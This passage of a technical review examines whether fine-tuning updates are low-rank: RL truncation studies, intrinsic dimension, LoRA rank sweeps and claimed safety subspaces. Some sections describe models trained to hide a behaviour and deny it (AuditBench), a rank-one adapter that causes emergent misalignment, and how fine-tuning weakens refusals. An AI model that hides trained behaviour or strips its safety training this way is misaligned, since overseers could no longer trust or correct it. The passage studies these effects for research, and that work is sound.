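Ye and colleagues examined what a rank-one model loses outside mathematics. Their plots of the singular values show one strong direction followed by a long tail that holds almost all the energy. They applied the same rescaled truncation to five released models and tested them on instruction-following (IF-Eval), general knowledge (MMLU) and questions about safety (SafetyBench). Each cell gives the score before and after truncation, with an uncertainty of one or two points:

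| Model | IF-Eval | MMLU | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-R1 | 78.2 → 74.6 | 74.3 → 71.2 | 77.4 → 73.2 |
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 38.7 → 31.6 | 78.0 → 74.8 | 82.3 → 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-DAPO | 53.4 → 46.7 | 86.5 → 83.4 | 86.6 → 82.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-DAPO-Math | 52.0 → 55.0 | 76.6 → 73.9 | 54.9 → 51.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Thinking-R1 | 60.9 → 57.7 | 61.5 → 67.8 | 45.2 → 66.1 |

SafetyBench scores fell by about four points in four of the models and rose by 21 points in the fifth, Llama3.1-8B-Thinking-R1. Ye and colleagues point out that only this model had also been through SFT, which may have damaged abilities that truncation partly restored.

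They conclude that the tail preserves the model's other abilities. However, their procedure deletes the tail and amplifies the top direction at the same time, and the amplification may cause the harm. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which appears to be the starting point of the first model in the table, scores 78.3 on SafetyBench. The full RL update lowers this to 77.4, and the amplified top direction alone lowers it to 73.2. Since the score is highest without any of the update, the tail may offset a side effect of the top direction instead of storing anything about safety. Adding only the top direction, at its original strength, would help to distinguish these explanations.

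Ye and colleagues also truncated during training, replacing the update so far with its top direction every ten steps. Training rewards were clearly lower than in ordinary RL, but accuracy on held-out problems was only slightly lower. Ye and colleagues suggest that the discarded directions mostly help the model fit its training problems. SafetyBench scores fell in these runs too. Since the weights could change freely between truncations, the runs don't show that training could succeed if the update were kept to one direction throughout.

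### When the head fails without the tail

Zhang and colleagues used DPO to train two LoRA adapters with r = 64, one on data that favoured short, direct tasks and the other on data that favoured tasks that need several steps. They split each update into its 16 strongest directions (the head) and the rest (the tail), then added only the head or only the tail, at its original strength, to the base model. "Trap" tasks are designed to catch shortcuts and overlong reasoning.

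| Added to the base model | Direct run, familiar tasks | Direct run, trap tasks | Multi-step run, familiar tasks | Multi-step run, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.1% | 32.9% | 16.1% | 8.6% |
| Full update | 22.6% | 50.6% | 21.0% | 1.3% |
| Head only | 0.7% | 21.2% | 2.6% | 17.5% |
| Tail only | 15.7% | 31.9% | 15.9% | 8.3% |

The tail alone changes almost nothing. The head alone changes the scores a great deal, and in that sense Zhang and colleagues are right that it carries the dominant change in behaviour. But it doesn't reproduce what training achieved. On familiar tasks, adding only the head makes the model much worse than the base model, while adding the full update makes it better.

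The paper measures similarity by the average difference in accuracy over six tests. By this measure, the head-only model is further from the fully trained model than the base model is. In the direct run, the head-only model differs from the fully trained model by 20 percentage points and the base model by 10. In the multi-step run, the differences are 12 and 11 points.

The effects of the head and the tail are therefore not additive. The tail does little by itself, but the head doesn't work well without it. A tail from the other run can't replace it. When Zhang and colleagues combined the head of one run with the tail of the other, the scores stayed within about three points of those for the head alone. One possible reason is that they counted an answer only if it followed a fixed marker and matched exactly, so if the head disrupted the format, the model would score near zero even if it could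 still solve the problems.

They also tested truncation after every training step. Keeping only the 16 strongest directions produced much less learning than ordinary training. In the direct run, accuracy on familiar tasks rose from 13.9% to 16.3%, compared with 27.8% for ordinary training. Keeping only the weaker directions, the tail, produced no learning. They conclude that learning needs the tail even though the tail is weak on its own.

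However, the method makes both outcomes likely. In tail-only training, the next step deletes any direction that grows strong enough to enter the top 16, so the model can hardly learn. In head-only training, a new direction has to enter the top 16 within a single step, or its growth is discarded. An ordinary LoRA run with r = 16 would be a better test of whether 16 directions are enough, because its directions can develop gradually.

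### Updates that are already close to rank one

Truncation removes much less when the update is concentrated in a few directions. AuditBench is a collection of 56 models, each trained with LoRA to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and then trained not to admit it. In one experiment on these models, most update matrices had stable ranks between 1 and 2, so the top direction held at least half of the energy. Scaling the truncated update back to its full norm would have multiplied it by at most 1.4 for these matrices, compared with 5.2 for the RL updates.

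The experimenters reduced every update to rank one and asked the models about unusual habits. An investigator model then read the replies and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 85–98% of attempts for models that had learned the behaviour from written documents about it, but in only 18–38% for models that had learned it from example conversations. Stable ranks were higher in the second group, so one direction kept less of the update. This may not explain the lower success rate, though, because the second group had also admitted the behaviour less often before being trained not to confess (10.5% of the time, compared with 59% for the first group).

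The experiment shows that some LoRA updates are so close to rank one that truncating them to their top direction keeps most of each one. It is not evidence that one direction would be enough for an update whose top direction holds 4% of the energy.

### Rank one over time is a different claim

Some papers on RL use "rank one" to describe the path of training instead of the update. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) collects the changes to a weight matrix at 500 training steps, writes each as one long row of numbers, and stacks the rows into a new matrix. It keeps only the top direction of that matrix. The resulting models retained nearly all the improvement in maths.

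This means that the weights moved roughly along a straight line, not that ΔW had rank one. If every training step added the same full-rank matrix D, the change after t steps would be tD. The stacked matrix would have rank one, even though every update had full rank.

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* that the top direction's share of ΔW grows early in RL training and is larger with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. They call this share an energy ratio, but calculate it as σ1 divided by the sum of the singular values, without squaring them. The LoRA result is partly automatic, because this ratio can't be lower than 1/r in a rank-r LoRA update.

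Chen and colleagues also dispute Cai and colleagues' claim that the top direction changes almost linearly during training, so early checkpoints can predict later ones. When they fitted straight lines to ten checkpoints and predicted the next five, the predictions for more than half of the parameters were worse than using the average. This result matters for attempts to shorten RL training, but not for whether one direction is enough at the end of training.

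### Controls for a truncation claim

The claim that a behaviour depends on a few top directions needs at least four comparisons.

Testing a random direction of the same norm shows what a change of that size does regardless of its direction. This control matters for RL because the behaviour may be easy to trigger. Cai and colleagues found that giving the base model only the first 20 tokens of a rank-one model's answer brought it close to the fully trained model's performance. A random direction as small as the RL update would probably do little, but this needs to be tested.

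Comparing the truncated update with the whole update scaled down evenly shows whether the choice of directions matters or only the size of the change. If truncation keeps a share s of the energy, multiplying the whole update by √s gives it the same norm as the truncated one. In Altaf's tests of Timber, this scaling did better on grade-school maths than choosing directions by stable rank.

Testing the model with other directions from the same update shows whether the top ones are special. Both sets should have the same norm, because otherwise a difference in results could come from the size of the change rather than its direction.

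**Tasks outside the training domain** show whether the truncated model has lost something that the main test can't detect.

| Study | Random direction | Whole update scaled | Other directions | Outside tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | no | no | yes | some |
| Ye and colleagues | no | no | no | yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | no | no | tail only | yes |
| Sun and Troitskii | no | no | yes, unequal norms | no |
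| Yang and colleagues | for merging only | for merging only | for merging only | no |
| AuditBench experiment | no | no | no | no |

Yang and colleagues ran their controls on a method that merges two checkpoints from one RL run, not on truncation, but one of the controls is a good example for truncation studies to follow. They measured how far their method moved the weights, then moved the same distance along the straight line between the two checkpoints. Accuracy on AIME24 was 54.2% for their method and 47.5% for the straight line, a difference of only eight correct answers out of 120.

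Two of the missing controls for the RL result would require no new training. One would multiply the whole RL update by 0.19, which gives it the same norm as the unamplified top direction. The other would replace the amplified direction in each matrix with a random one.

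## Intrinsic dimension and the smallest adapter that works

Measuring intrinsic dimension means restricting the update before training starts, whereas truncation removes directions from a finished update. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor et al., 2018) introduced the method for small neural networks, and *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied it to language models.

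### How random-subspace training works

Write all D weights of a model as one long list, θ₀. Draw a random matrix P with D rows and d columns, and keep it fixed. Then train only a short list z of d numbers, which starts at zero:

$$\theta=\theta_0+Pz$$

Each number in z moves the whole model along one random direction. The researcher trains with a small d, tests the model, and repeats with larger values until the model reaches 90% of ordinary training's score. The smallest d that reaches this threshold is the intrinsic dimension.

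Li and colleagues illustrate intrinsic dimension with a problem that doesn't involve a neural network. The task is to choose 1,000 numbers, in ten groups of 100, so that the first group sums to 1, the second to 2, and so on. These ten conditions leave a 990-dimensional space of solutions. A random nine-dimensional subspace almost certainly misses this space, while a ten-dimensional one almost certainly intersects it. The intrinsic dimension is therefore 10, the same as the number of conditions.

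Li and colleagues measured an intrinsic dimension of about 750 for a network with 199,210 weights that classifies handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset). Across 20 networks of different widths and depths, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.3. Nearly every extra weight therefore enlarged the set of solutions without making one harder to find.

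*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) makes this exact by defining intrinsic dimension as the smallest d at which a random d-dimensional plane meets the set of solutions with probability one. It also shows that the measured value can be higher. In one test, a small network had to imitate another network with 50 inputs. The theory puts the intrinsic dimension between 1,060 and 1,120, but gradient descent needed more dimensions than that to succeed. Success at some d is therefore evidence that d numbers are enough, but failure doesn't show that they are too few, because a random subspace can contain a solution that training fails to find.

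### The 2020 figures for language models

In fine-tuning, θ₀ is the list of pretrained weights, so z = 0 gives the pretrained model. Aghajanyan and colleagues worked with BERT and RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019 that researchers mostly fine-tuned to classify text. Their main obstacle was storing P. For RoBERTa-large, which has about 355 million weights, a dense P with 1,000 columns would take 1.42 terabytes. They instead used the Fastfood transform, which multiplies by an approximately random matrix without storing it.

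MRPC is a task with about 3,700 training examples in which the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. Its intrinsic dimension was 1,861 for BERT-base, which has 110 million weights, and 322 for RoBERTa-large.

They also tried a structure-aware variant. A plain random projection treats all layers alike, although some may matter more than others for a task. The variant gives each layer i a trainable scale λ_i:

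$$\theta_i=\theta_{0,i}+\lambda_i\,(Pz)_i$$

With m layers, z has d − m entries, so the total is still d. This lowered the figures on MRPC to 1,608 for BERT-base and 207 for RoBERTa-large. The RoBERTa-large figure is the source of the often repeated statement that 200 parameters are enough to fine-tune a language model.

Aghajanyan and colleagues also retrained RoBERTa-base from scratch and took measurements every 10,000 steps. The intrinsic dimension of six classification tasks fell as pretraining went on. Larger models also tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions on MRPC. Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret these results to mean that pretraining gives a model features that allow a short description of a new task.

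### One trained number can give a full-rank update

None of these figures describes the rank of ΔW. Suppose d = 1 and P is dense with independent random entries. Training then sets a single number, and the update to each weight matrix is that number times a fixed random matrix. If the matrix is 4096 by 4096, its update has rank 4,096 and a stable rank of about 1,024, the same as for pure noise.

The rank of the weight change depends on the type of projection, even when the task is the same and only one number is trained. Li and colleagues also used a sparse P in which only one in every √D entries is nonzero. For a model with 7 billion weights, that leaves about 200 nonzero entries in a 4096-by-4096 matrix, so its rank is at most about 200.

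A low rank doesn't imply a low intrinsic dimension either, because rank describes a single update, while intrinsic dimension depends on how plentiful the solutions are. A rank-one LoRA update of a 4096-by-4096 matrix already has 8,192 trainable numbers, and the intrinsic dimension can be much higher. If exactly one update solved a task, and it had rank one, a random subspace would need all 16,777,216 dimensions to be sure of containing it.

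For the same reason, we can infer almost nothing about the full fine-tuning update from a low intrinsic dimension. A random 322-dimensional subspace of RoBERTa-large's weights contains, on average, 322/355,000,000 (about 0.00009%) of the energy of any fixed update. Every update in the subspace is therefore nearly perpendicular to the one from full fine-tuning, so the run restricted to that subspace must have found a different solution.

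### Two other meanings of the name

In random matrix theory, "intrinsic dimension" can also mean the trace of a matrix divided by its largest eigenvalue, a ratio that some papers call effective rank. For ΔWᵀΔW, this ratio equals the stable rank of ΔW, which can be computed with one SVD and no retraining.

In data analysis, intrinsic dimension is a property of a cloud of points, such as the activation vectors of many prompts. Many estimators use the distances between near neighbours. If doubling the radius around a typical point multiplies the number of neighbours by eight, the cloud is locally three-dimensional, because 2³ = 8. Points along the handrail of a spiral staircase have an intrinsic dimension of 1, although they span all three dimensions of space. Li and colleagues distinguish this measure of how many numbers are needed to describe the data from their own, which is how many are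 needed to specify a model that solves the task.

### How much the 90% target matters

Li and colleagues first required 100% of the ordinary score, but the resulting d varied widely. Matching a well-tuned model could take nearly all D dimensions, but d could also drop sharply when the restriction slightly improved the score by preventing overfitting. They settled on 90% because small amounts of noise in the score then have less effect on d. *Behemoth* (Iofinova and Alistarh, 2026) reports a related benefit of restricting updates. In a 31-million-parameter model trained on synthetic data, limiting the rank of the update sometimes made fact edits more effective.

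The choice of target score still matters a great deal. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a ResNet (an image classifier) needed between 1,000 and 2,000 dimensions to reach 90% of the score of LeNet, an older and weaker network, but between 20,000 and 50,000 to reach 90% of its own full score. Adam generally gave higher intrinsic dimensions than plain gradient descent, partly because it scored better in ordinary training, which raised the target.

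Li and colleagues ran each MNIST setting three times and found that results varied little with the random projection. But they report LeNet's intrinsic dimension on MNIST as 290 in one place and 225 in another, so small differences between published figures mean little.

A worse problem for fine-tuning is that a model may reach 90% of the final score with only a small part of the improvement that training added. On MRPC, always giving the more common answer scores 68.4%. RoBERTa-base scores 89.3% after full fine-tuning, so the 90% target is 80.4%. A model can reach that with 57% of full fine-tuning's improvement over the constant answer.

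*Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* (Zhang, Liu and Shao, 2023) includes runs in which the encoder (the main stack of layers) stayed frozen and only the embedding and output layers were trained. On two of eight tasks, these runs reached more than 90% of the full fine-tuning score for both BERT and RoBERTa, so by the 90% rule the encoder's intrinsic dimension on those tasks would be zero.

A control with random labels shows that intrinsic dimension rises with how much a network has to learn. When Li and colleagues gave the MNIST images random labels, which a network could only memorise, the intrinsic dimension of one network rose from 750 to 190,000, or 3.8 dimensions per label. They measured this on the training images, since no network can predict random labels for new ones. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way left the fully connected network's intrinsic dimension at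 750 but raised LeNet's from 290 to 1,400, because LeNet relies on neighbouring pixels being related. Intrinsic dimension is therefore a property of the model and task together.

### Subspaces that the task has chosen

Zhang and colleagues replaced the random subspace with one taken from training. They fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base in the ordinary way, saved the weights after each of 32 epochs (64 for the largest task), and used SVD to find the directions that these checkpoints span. Then they went back to the pretrained model and trained it only along those directions, with 32 numbers per layer. The average scores on eight tasks were:

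| What could change in the encoder | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.8 | 57.0 |
| 32 random directions per layer | 72.5 | 71.1 |
| 32 directions from earlier training | 81.2 | 84.4 |
| Everything | 82.1 | 85.4 |

The chosen directions recovered 93% of the encoder's contribution for BERT and 96% for RoBERTa. Random directions, used as a control, recovered 22% and 50%, which shows that the choice of directions matters far more than their number.

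However, finding the subspace required a first training run that updated every weight. The subspace contains that run's final checkpoint, so it was certain to contain a good solution. The count of 32 numbers per layer also excludes the embedding layer, which stayed fully trainable and has more than 20 million weights in BERT-base.

Zhang and colleagues avoided the first problem with a transfer test, in which they combined directions from seven tasks and used them to train on the eighth. BERT averaged 76.5 in these subspaces, compared with 70.8 in random ones of about the same size. Several tasks therefore share some useful directions, although training along them fell well short of full fine-tuning. Like the rank-one paths described for RL, these are directions in the space of all of a layer's weights, and each can be a full-rank change to every matrix.

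### LoRA rank sweeps

A LoRA rank sweep is a similar test with a different restriction. The researcher trains adapters with r = 1, 2, 4 and so on, and looks for the smallest r that matches full fine-tuning. Like the original LoRA results on GPT-3, the sweep shows only which rank is sufficient.

In 2025, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using the best learning rate found for each setting. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best for full fine-tuning, so comparing them at a single rate would have put one at a disadvantage.

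In SFT, higher-rank adapters learned at about the same pace as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, the smallest ones soonest. The rank needed to match full fine-tuning therefore grows with the amount of training, which helps explain why even r = 256 was not enough for Biderman and colleagues after 20 billion tokens of code.

In RL on mathematics problems, rank one matched full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines had expected this after estimating how much information the training provides. Marking an answer right or wrong gives at most one bit, so training on 10,000 problems with 32 answers each gives at most 320,000 bits. A rank-one adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million trainable parameters. Rank one therefore severely restricts the shape of each matrix's update but barely limits how much the update can store.

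An adapter's performance depends on where its trainable parameters are as well as how many it has. Adapters with r = 128 on the feed-forward matrices did better than adapters with r = 256 on the attention matrices, although both had about 250 million trainable parameters.

Ye and colleagues trained a rank-one adapter with RL and compared it with the strongest direction of the full RL update. They report a cosine near zero, but the formula they print is the norm of the two matrices' entry-by-entry product divided by the product of their norms, which isn't a cosine. For two identical 4096-by-4096 matrices whose entries all have the same size, it gives 1/4,096. If they used the formula as printed, the result would have been near zero whether or not the adapter had learned the same direction.

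The angles they measured between the singular vectors are better evidence. The adapter consistently matched the full update more closely in output direction than in input direction. This suggests that the two updates write partly similar directions into the model's activations but respond to different inputs. They did not compare two full RL runs with different seeds, which would show how much similarity to expect.

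### RL with 13 trained numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went far below rank-one LoRA. Their method, TinyLoRA, takes the strongest r singular directions of each pretrained matrix, written UΣVᵀ, and trains only the weights v_i of a few fixed random r-by-r matrices P_i:

$$\Delta W=U\Sigma\Big(\sum_i v_iP_i\Big)V^{\mathsf T}$$

Several matrices can share the same v, so the whole model can have a single trainable number. In the main experiments r was 2, so no update could have a rank above 2. With one trained number, a dense random projection gives full rank, while TinyLoRA gives rank 2 at most. In both cases the designer decided the rank before training.

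Training 13 parameters with RL on GSM8K raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. SFT with the same adapters reached only 83% and 84%. Morris and colleagues suggest that SFT has to learn every detail of the example answers, relevant or not, while the reward in RL identifies which details matter. However, the two methods also trained on different text, since SFT used answers from the dataset and RL used the model's own. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that SFT on the model's own answers might behave differently.

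Part of the gain could come from format. When Morris and colleagues trained on a harder dataset, they used a different evaluation, in which the same untrained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K instead of 76%. The change in evaluation thus raised the score by up to 12 points, compared with the 15 points gained by training 13 numbers. They propose that the model already contains the knowledge it needs and that training mainly changes its style, for example by making its answers longer.

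The harder dataset gives a better test. These are the average scores of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Trained numbers | Average score | Share of full score | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3 | 73.0% | 0% |
| 13 | 50.1 | 90.8% | 66% |
| 49 | 49.6 | 89.9% | 62% |
| 196 | 53.2 | 96.4% | 87% |
| 392 | 54.4 | 98.6% | 95% |
| 7.6 billion (all) | 55.2 | 100% | 100% |

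Training 13 parameters is enough to reach 90% of the score from training all of them, but for 90% of the improvement over the original model, 196 are too few and 392 are enough. The choice of target therefore changes the answer by a factor of about 30. The exact percentages are uncertain because the scores for training no parameters and all parameters come from another group's paper, and two of the six benchmarks have only a few dozen problems.

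The result also depends on the model. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers, and Morris and colleagues estimate that Qwen models need about a tenth as many as Llama models for the same performance. They note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. They tested only mathematics.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to calculate guarantees about performance on new problems. These guarantees become tighter as the update takes fewer bits to describe. They apply to the compact model itself, so for purposes like this it doesn't matter what update an unrestricted run would produce.

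### A rank-one adapter that misaligns a model

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) re-tests a 2025 setup that produced this effect with a rank-one LoRA adapter. The setup trains Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice. A single adapter changes one matrix, so it has at most about 19,000 trainable parameters in a model with 14 billion parameters.

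The rank-one adapter is still a strong intervention, though it acts in a single direction at one place in the network. LoRA normally multiplies its update by α/r, where r is the rank and α is a setting that the researcher chooses. The rank-one adapter has α = 256, which gives a factor of 256. The rank-32 adapters in the same paper have α = 64, which gives a factor of 2.

It shows that such a push is enough to cause broad misalignment. But someone trying to detect or remove misalignment in a fully fine-tuned model can't assume it is confined to one direction of one matrix.

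### Estimates for alignment training are scarce

The figures of 1,861 and 207 come from classification tasks. There seem to be no published random-subspace estimates for instruction tuning, preference training or safety training in current models. The nearest evidence is the SFT sweep by Thinking Machines, which includes an instruction-following dataset, Tulu 3, as one of its two datasets. The sweep compares prediction loss across ranks but does not estimate intrinsic dimension.

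Choosing the score is one difficulty. A few random directions that made a model refuse every request would pass a 90% target based only on refusals of harmful ones, so the score would also have to count helpful answers to harmless requests. Preference accuracy has the same problem as MRPC. Altaf's DPO model preferred the chosen answer 65% of the time, so the 90% target would be 58.5%, and guessing already gives 50%. A target based on the improvement over the starting model would be more informative.

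Altaf's preference pairs with half the labels swapped would make a useful control for such an experiment. As with the random labels on MNIST, a researcher could compare the number of dimensions a model needs to fit the real preferences in its training data with the number it needs to memorise the scrambled ones. If the real preferences needed far fewer, that would be evidence that they follow a pattern the pretrained model can represent compactly.

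## Claims that safety training has its own subspace or signature

Some researchers claim that safety occupies a few directions of its own in the weights. If so, a developer could protect or restore those directions without affecting the model's other abilities. Another claim is that an update's singular values reveal what the training was for, which would let an auditor spot harmful fine-tuning without running the model.

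A safety subspace would have to be both small and distinct, and a low rank shows only that it is small. To show that it is distinct, researchers have to compare it with a subspace of the same size from random numbers or from training without safety content.

### Two proposed safety subspaces

Fine-tuning a chat model can weaken its refusals, even when the new data are harmless. *LSSF* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) restores them by adding back part of a "safety vector", the difference between the aligned model's weights and those of a less safe copy. The method runs 128 harmful requests with refusals through the aligned model, standardises the outputs of each weight matrix, and applies SVD to those outputs rather than to the safety vector itself. The r strongest output directions form the subspace, and the method adds back only the part of the safety vector whose outputs lie in it.

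The projected safety vector therefore cannot have a rank above r, whatever safety is like. To choose r, Zhou and colleagues take the energy shares p_i of the outputs and keep enough directions to retain a set share η of the entropy:

$$\frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{r}p_i\ln p_i}{-\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\ln p_i}>\eta$$

This rule can keep many directions. With η = 0.9, a value they use in some experiments, it would keep 894 of the 1,000 directions in the running example (one singular value of 20 and 999 of 1). With a top singular value of 200, which brings the energy rank down to 1, the rule would still keep 891. The strongest direction's share of the energy is then close to 1, so it adds little to the entropy, and most of the entropy comes from the other 999 directions.

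In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the share of directions the rule kept differed by more than 30% between the query and value matrices. If that means percentage points, the rule kept over 300 of the value matrix's 1,024 directions. Unless the researchers amplified the kept directions, refusal rates approached 100% only when η was above 0.8.

LSSF works well as a repair method in Zhou and colleagues' tests. After fine-tuning on news classification, Llama-3.1-8B refused only 4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set. LSSF raised this to 100%, while classification accuracy went from 86% to 85%. An earlier method that adds the safety vector without this projection reached 51% refusals and lowered accuracy to 69%. The projection clearly helps, but they did not try a random subspace of the same rank or one built from harmless requests. The outputs they decompose reflect all of the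 model's processing of a request, including parsing the language, so a subspace from harmless requests might have worked too.

Their closest comparison is DARE, which deletes random entries of an update and scales up the rest. In one experiment, DARE's scores match those of the unprojected safety update to the last digit on six of seven tests, so the comparison gives little evidence about which directions matter. They also offer a proof that the subspace leaves out the part of the safety vector that harms other abilities, but the proof assumes that this part is not among the strongest output directions, which is the point in dispute.

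Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) decompose the weight update itself in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*. They train LoRA adapters to refuse harmful requests and compare the adapter's eight strongest input directions with the eight strongest of the original weight matrix. Their similarity score is the largest cosine between a direction in one set and a direction in the other. It was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. They conclude that LoRA puts safety in a subspace nearly perpendicular to the model's existing abilities.

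Random adapters would give a similar result. The cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions is typically about 0.016. Each pair of matrices gives 64 such cosines, and a model has about 200 pairs, so the largest cosine would be about 0.06 by chance. The eight strongest directions are also only a tiny part of what a pretrained matrix does. A 4096-by-4096 matrix of full rank responds to every input direction, so no update can be perpendicular to all of it.

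Mou and colleagues also trained adapters of the same rank on finance and code, as controls without safety content. These adapters resembled the original weights more than the safety adapter did, and harmed general performance more. This is evidence that refusal training with LoRA is less intrusive than some other training, though each comparison used one dataset and one model. It doesn't show that safety has its own subspace, because they compared each adapter with the original weights, not with the other adapters.

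The behavioural results need similar caution. On Qwen2.5-7B, the LoRA adapter cut the success rate of one set of attacks from 40% to 8% and barely changed general test scores. Full fine-tuning on the same safety data cut the success rate to 0.05% but lowered several of those scores. The LoRA model learned less refusal, which may partly explain why its general scores changed less.

The researchers set the LoRA rank to eight. They report that the number of non-negligible singular values "exactly equals the LoRA rank" and take this number as the dimension of the safety subspace. A rank-eight adapter trained on unrelated data, such as recipes, would almost always give the same number.

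| Study | Matrix decomposed | Choice of rank | Control of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Outputs of each weight matrix on harmful requests | Share of entropy | None |
| Mou and colleagues | LoRA update and original weights | Fixed at 8 | Finance and code adapters, no random subspace |
| Ponkshe and colleagues | Full update from alignment or safety tuning | Set fractions, from 1% to 99% of directions | Random matrix, and random directions from the same update |

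Other papers also fix or limit the rank in advance. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) restores refusals with a rank-one edit whose direction comes from the aligned model. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) find that fine-tuning on a single refusal can restore safety, and explain this by the low rank of the safety gradient. But a gradient's rank can't exceed the number of tokens, which is a few dozen for one short example. The right comparison would be a gradient from an equally short cooking question. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) proves that a low-rank safety subspace is easier to recover from interpretable features than from raw activations. The proof defines such a subspace at the start, so it can't be evidence that one exists.

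### Testing whether the subspace is specific to safety

The controls in the last row of the table come from *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* by Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025). For five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they computed the alignment update, the difference in weights between the base and the aligned model. They then fine-tuned the aligned model separately on mathematics and on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each new update that writes to the alignment update's strongest output directions.

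Ponkshe and colleagues found that those directions matter for both the harmful update and the mathematical one, whereas directions specific to safety should matter only for the harmful one. They also found that the energy of both updates was spread almost evenly, so a quarter of the directions held about a quarter of the energy, whichever ones they chose.

The next table shows how much of each change remained with a quarter of the directions. The percentages come from the paper's rounded scores. "Strongest" means the alignment update's strongest directions, and "random" means directions picked at random from the same update.

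| Model | Maths gain kept, strongest | Maths gain kept, random | Harmful change kept, strongest | Harmful change kept, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 20% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35% | 13% | 39% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 17% |
| Llama-2-7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |
| Average | 29% | 19% | 38% | 17% |

The strongest directions beat the random ones for harmful training in every model and for mathematics in four of five. The average advantage is about 21 percentage points for harmful training and 10 for mathematics. Ponkshe and colleagues describe the two effects as equal, but the alignment directions may have somewhat more to do with safety than that description implies. The maths figures are too rough to settle this, because full fine-tuning raised some scores by only 7 points and the paper rounds to the nearest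 point.

They also tried using the subspace to filter out harmful learning. They fine-tuned on mathematics mixed with 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the update in the alignment subspace. Compared with removing random directions, this made maths scores fall faster but reduced harmfulness at about the same rate, so as a defence it would lose more useful learning for no extra safety. General knowledge scores and refusals of harmless questions stayed stable, so overall damage to the model doesn't explain the result.

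Ponkshe and colleagues also measured the overlap between the main output directions of the alignment, harmful training and mathematics updates. All pairs overlapped more than chance would predict, but alignment and harmful training never had the largest overlap in any layer of any model. They conclude that safety is entangled with general learning. Repeating the test with DPO on the smallest Llama model gave the same pattern.

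The shared setup may explain part of this. The maths and harmful runs started from the same aligned model and used the same settings, while the developer had produced the alignment update in a very different way. The overlap measure also ignores signs and may mostly reflect directions that fine-tuning uses in general, as in Altaf's instruction and Wikipedia runs. A small part specific to safety could go unnoticed.

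*AsFT* (2025) treats the alignment update as one signed direction in the space of all weights and measures its cosine similarity with harmful, harmless and random updates of Llama-2-7B. It argues that safety is more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others, which could be true even if no subspace were exclusive to safety.

Ponkshe and colleagues' result does not directly refute the LoRA claim either, because they projected onto output directions and Mou and colleagues compared input directions. The result bears more closely on LSSF, which also selects output directions, but Zhou and colleagues don't discuss it. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a single direction in a model's activations can strongly affect refusal, but they object to treating such directions as a stable subspace that holds only safety.

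In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether four published methods for finding the weights, neurons or layers responsible for safety give stable results when the data changes. They ran each method with ten safety datasets, but could not reproduce the layer method. For each of the others, they divided the number of components the method selected with all ten datasets by the number it selected with at least one. Most ratios were between 0.28 and 0.72, where perfect agreement would give 1.

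These ratios are lower than a fixed safety region should produce, but far above the roughly one in ten million expected from ten random selections of 20% of the weights. When Li and colleagues removed the components that also mattered for ordinary requests, the ratio for the neuron method on Llama-2-7B fell from 0.62 to 0.16. The components shared across datasets were therefore largely ones that the model also uses for harmless requests, which fits the entanglement that Ponkshe and colleagues describe.

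For a method based on LoRA weights, the ratio was 0.39 on Llama-3-8B and only 0.01 on Mistral-7B. The choice of measure partly explains this, because two adapters can make the same update BA with quite different large entries in B and A. Doubling every entry of B and halving every entry of A leaves BA unchanged, and so does mixing the columns of B if the rows of A change to compensate. It would be better to compare the products BA.

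### Can the spectrum reveal the training objective?

Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, asked whether a classifier could tell from an adapter's weights what it was trained to do. Paul made 38 adapters of rank 8 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct:

| Adapters | Number |
|---|---|
| SFT on preferred answers ("healthy") | 10 |
| DPO with harmlessness preferences reversed | 8 |
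| DPO with helpfulness preferences reversed | 6 |
| Built from activation differences, without training | 10 |
| Left over from a pilot study | 4 |

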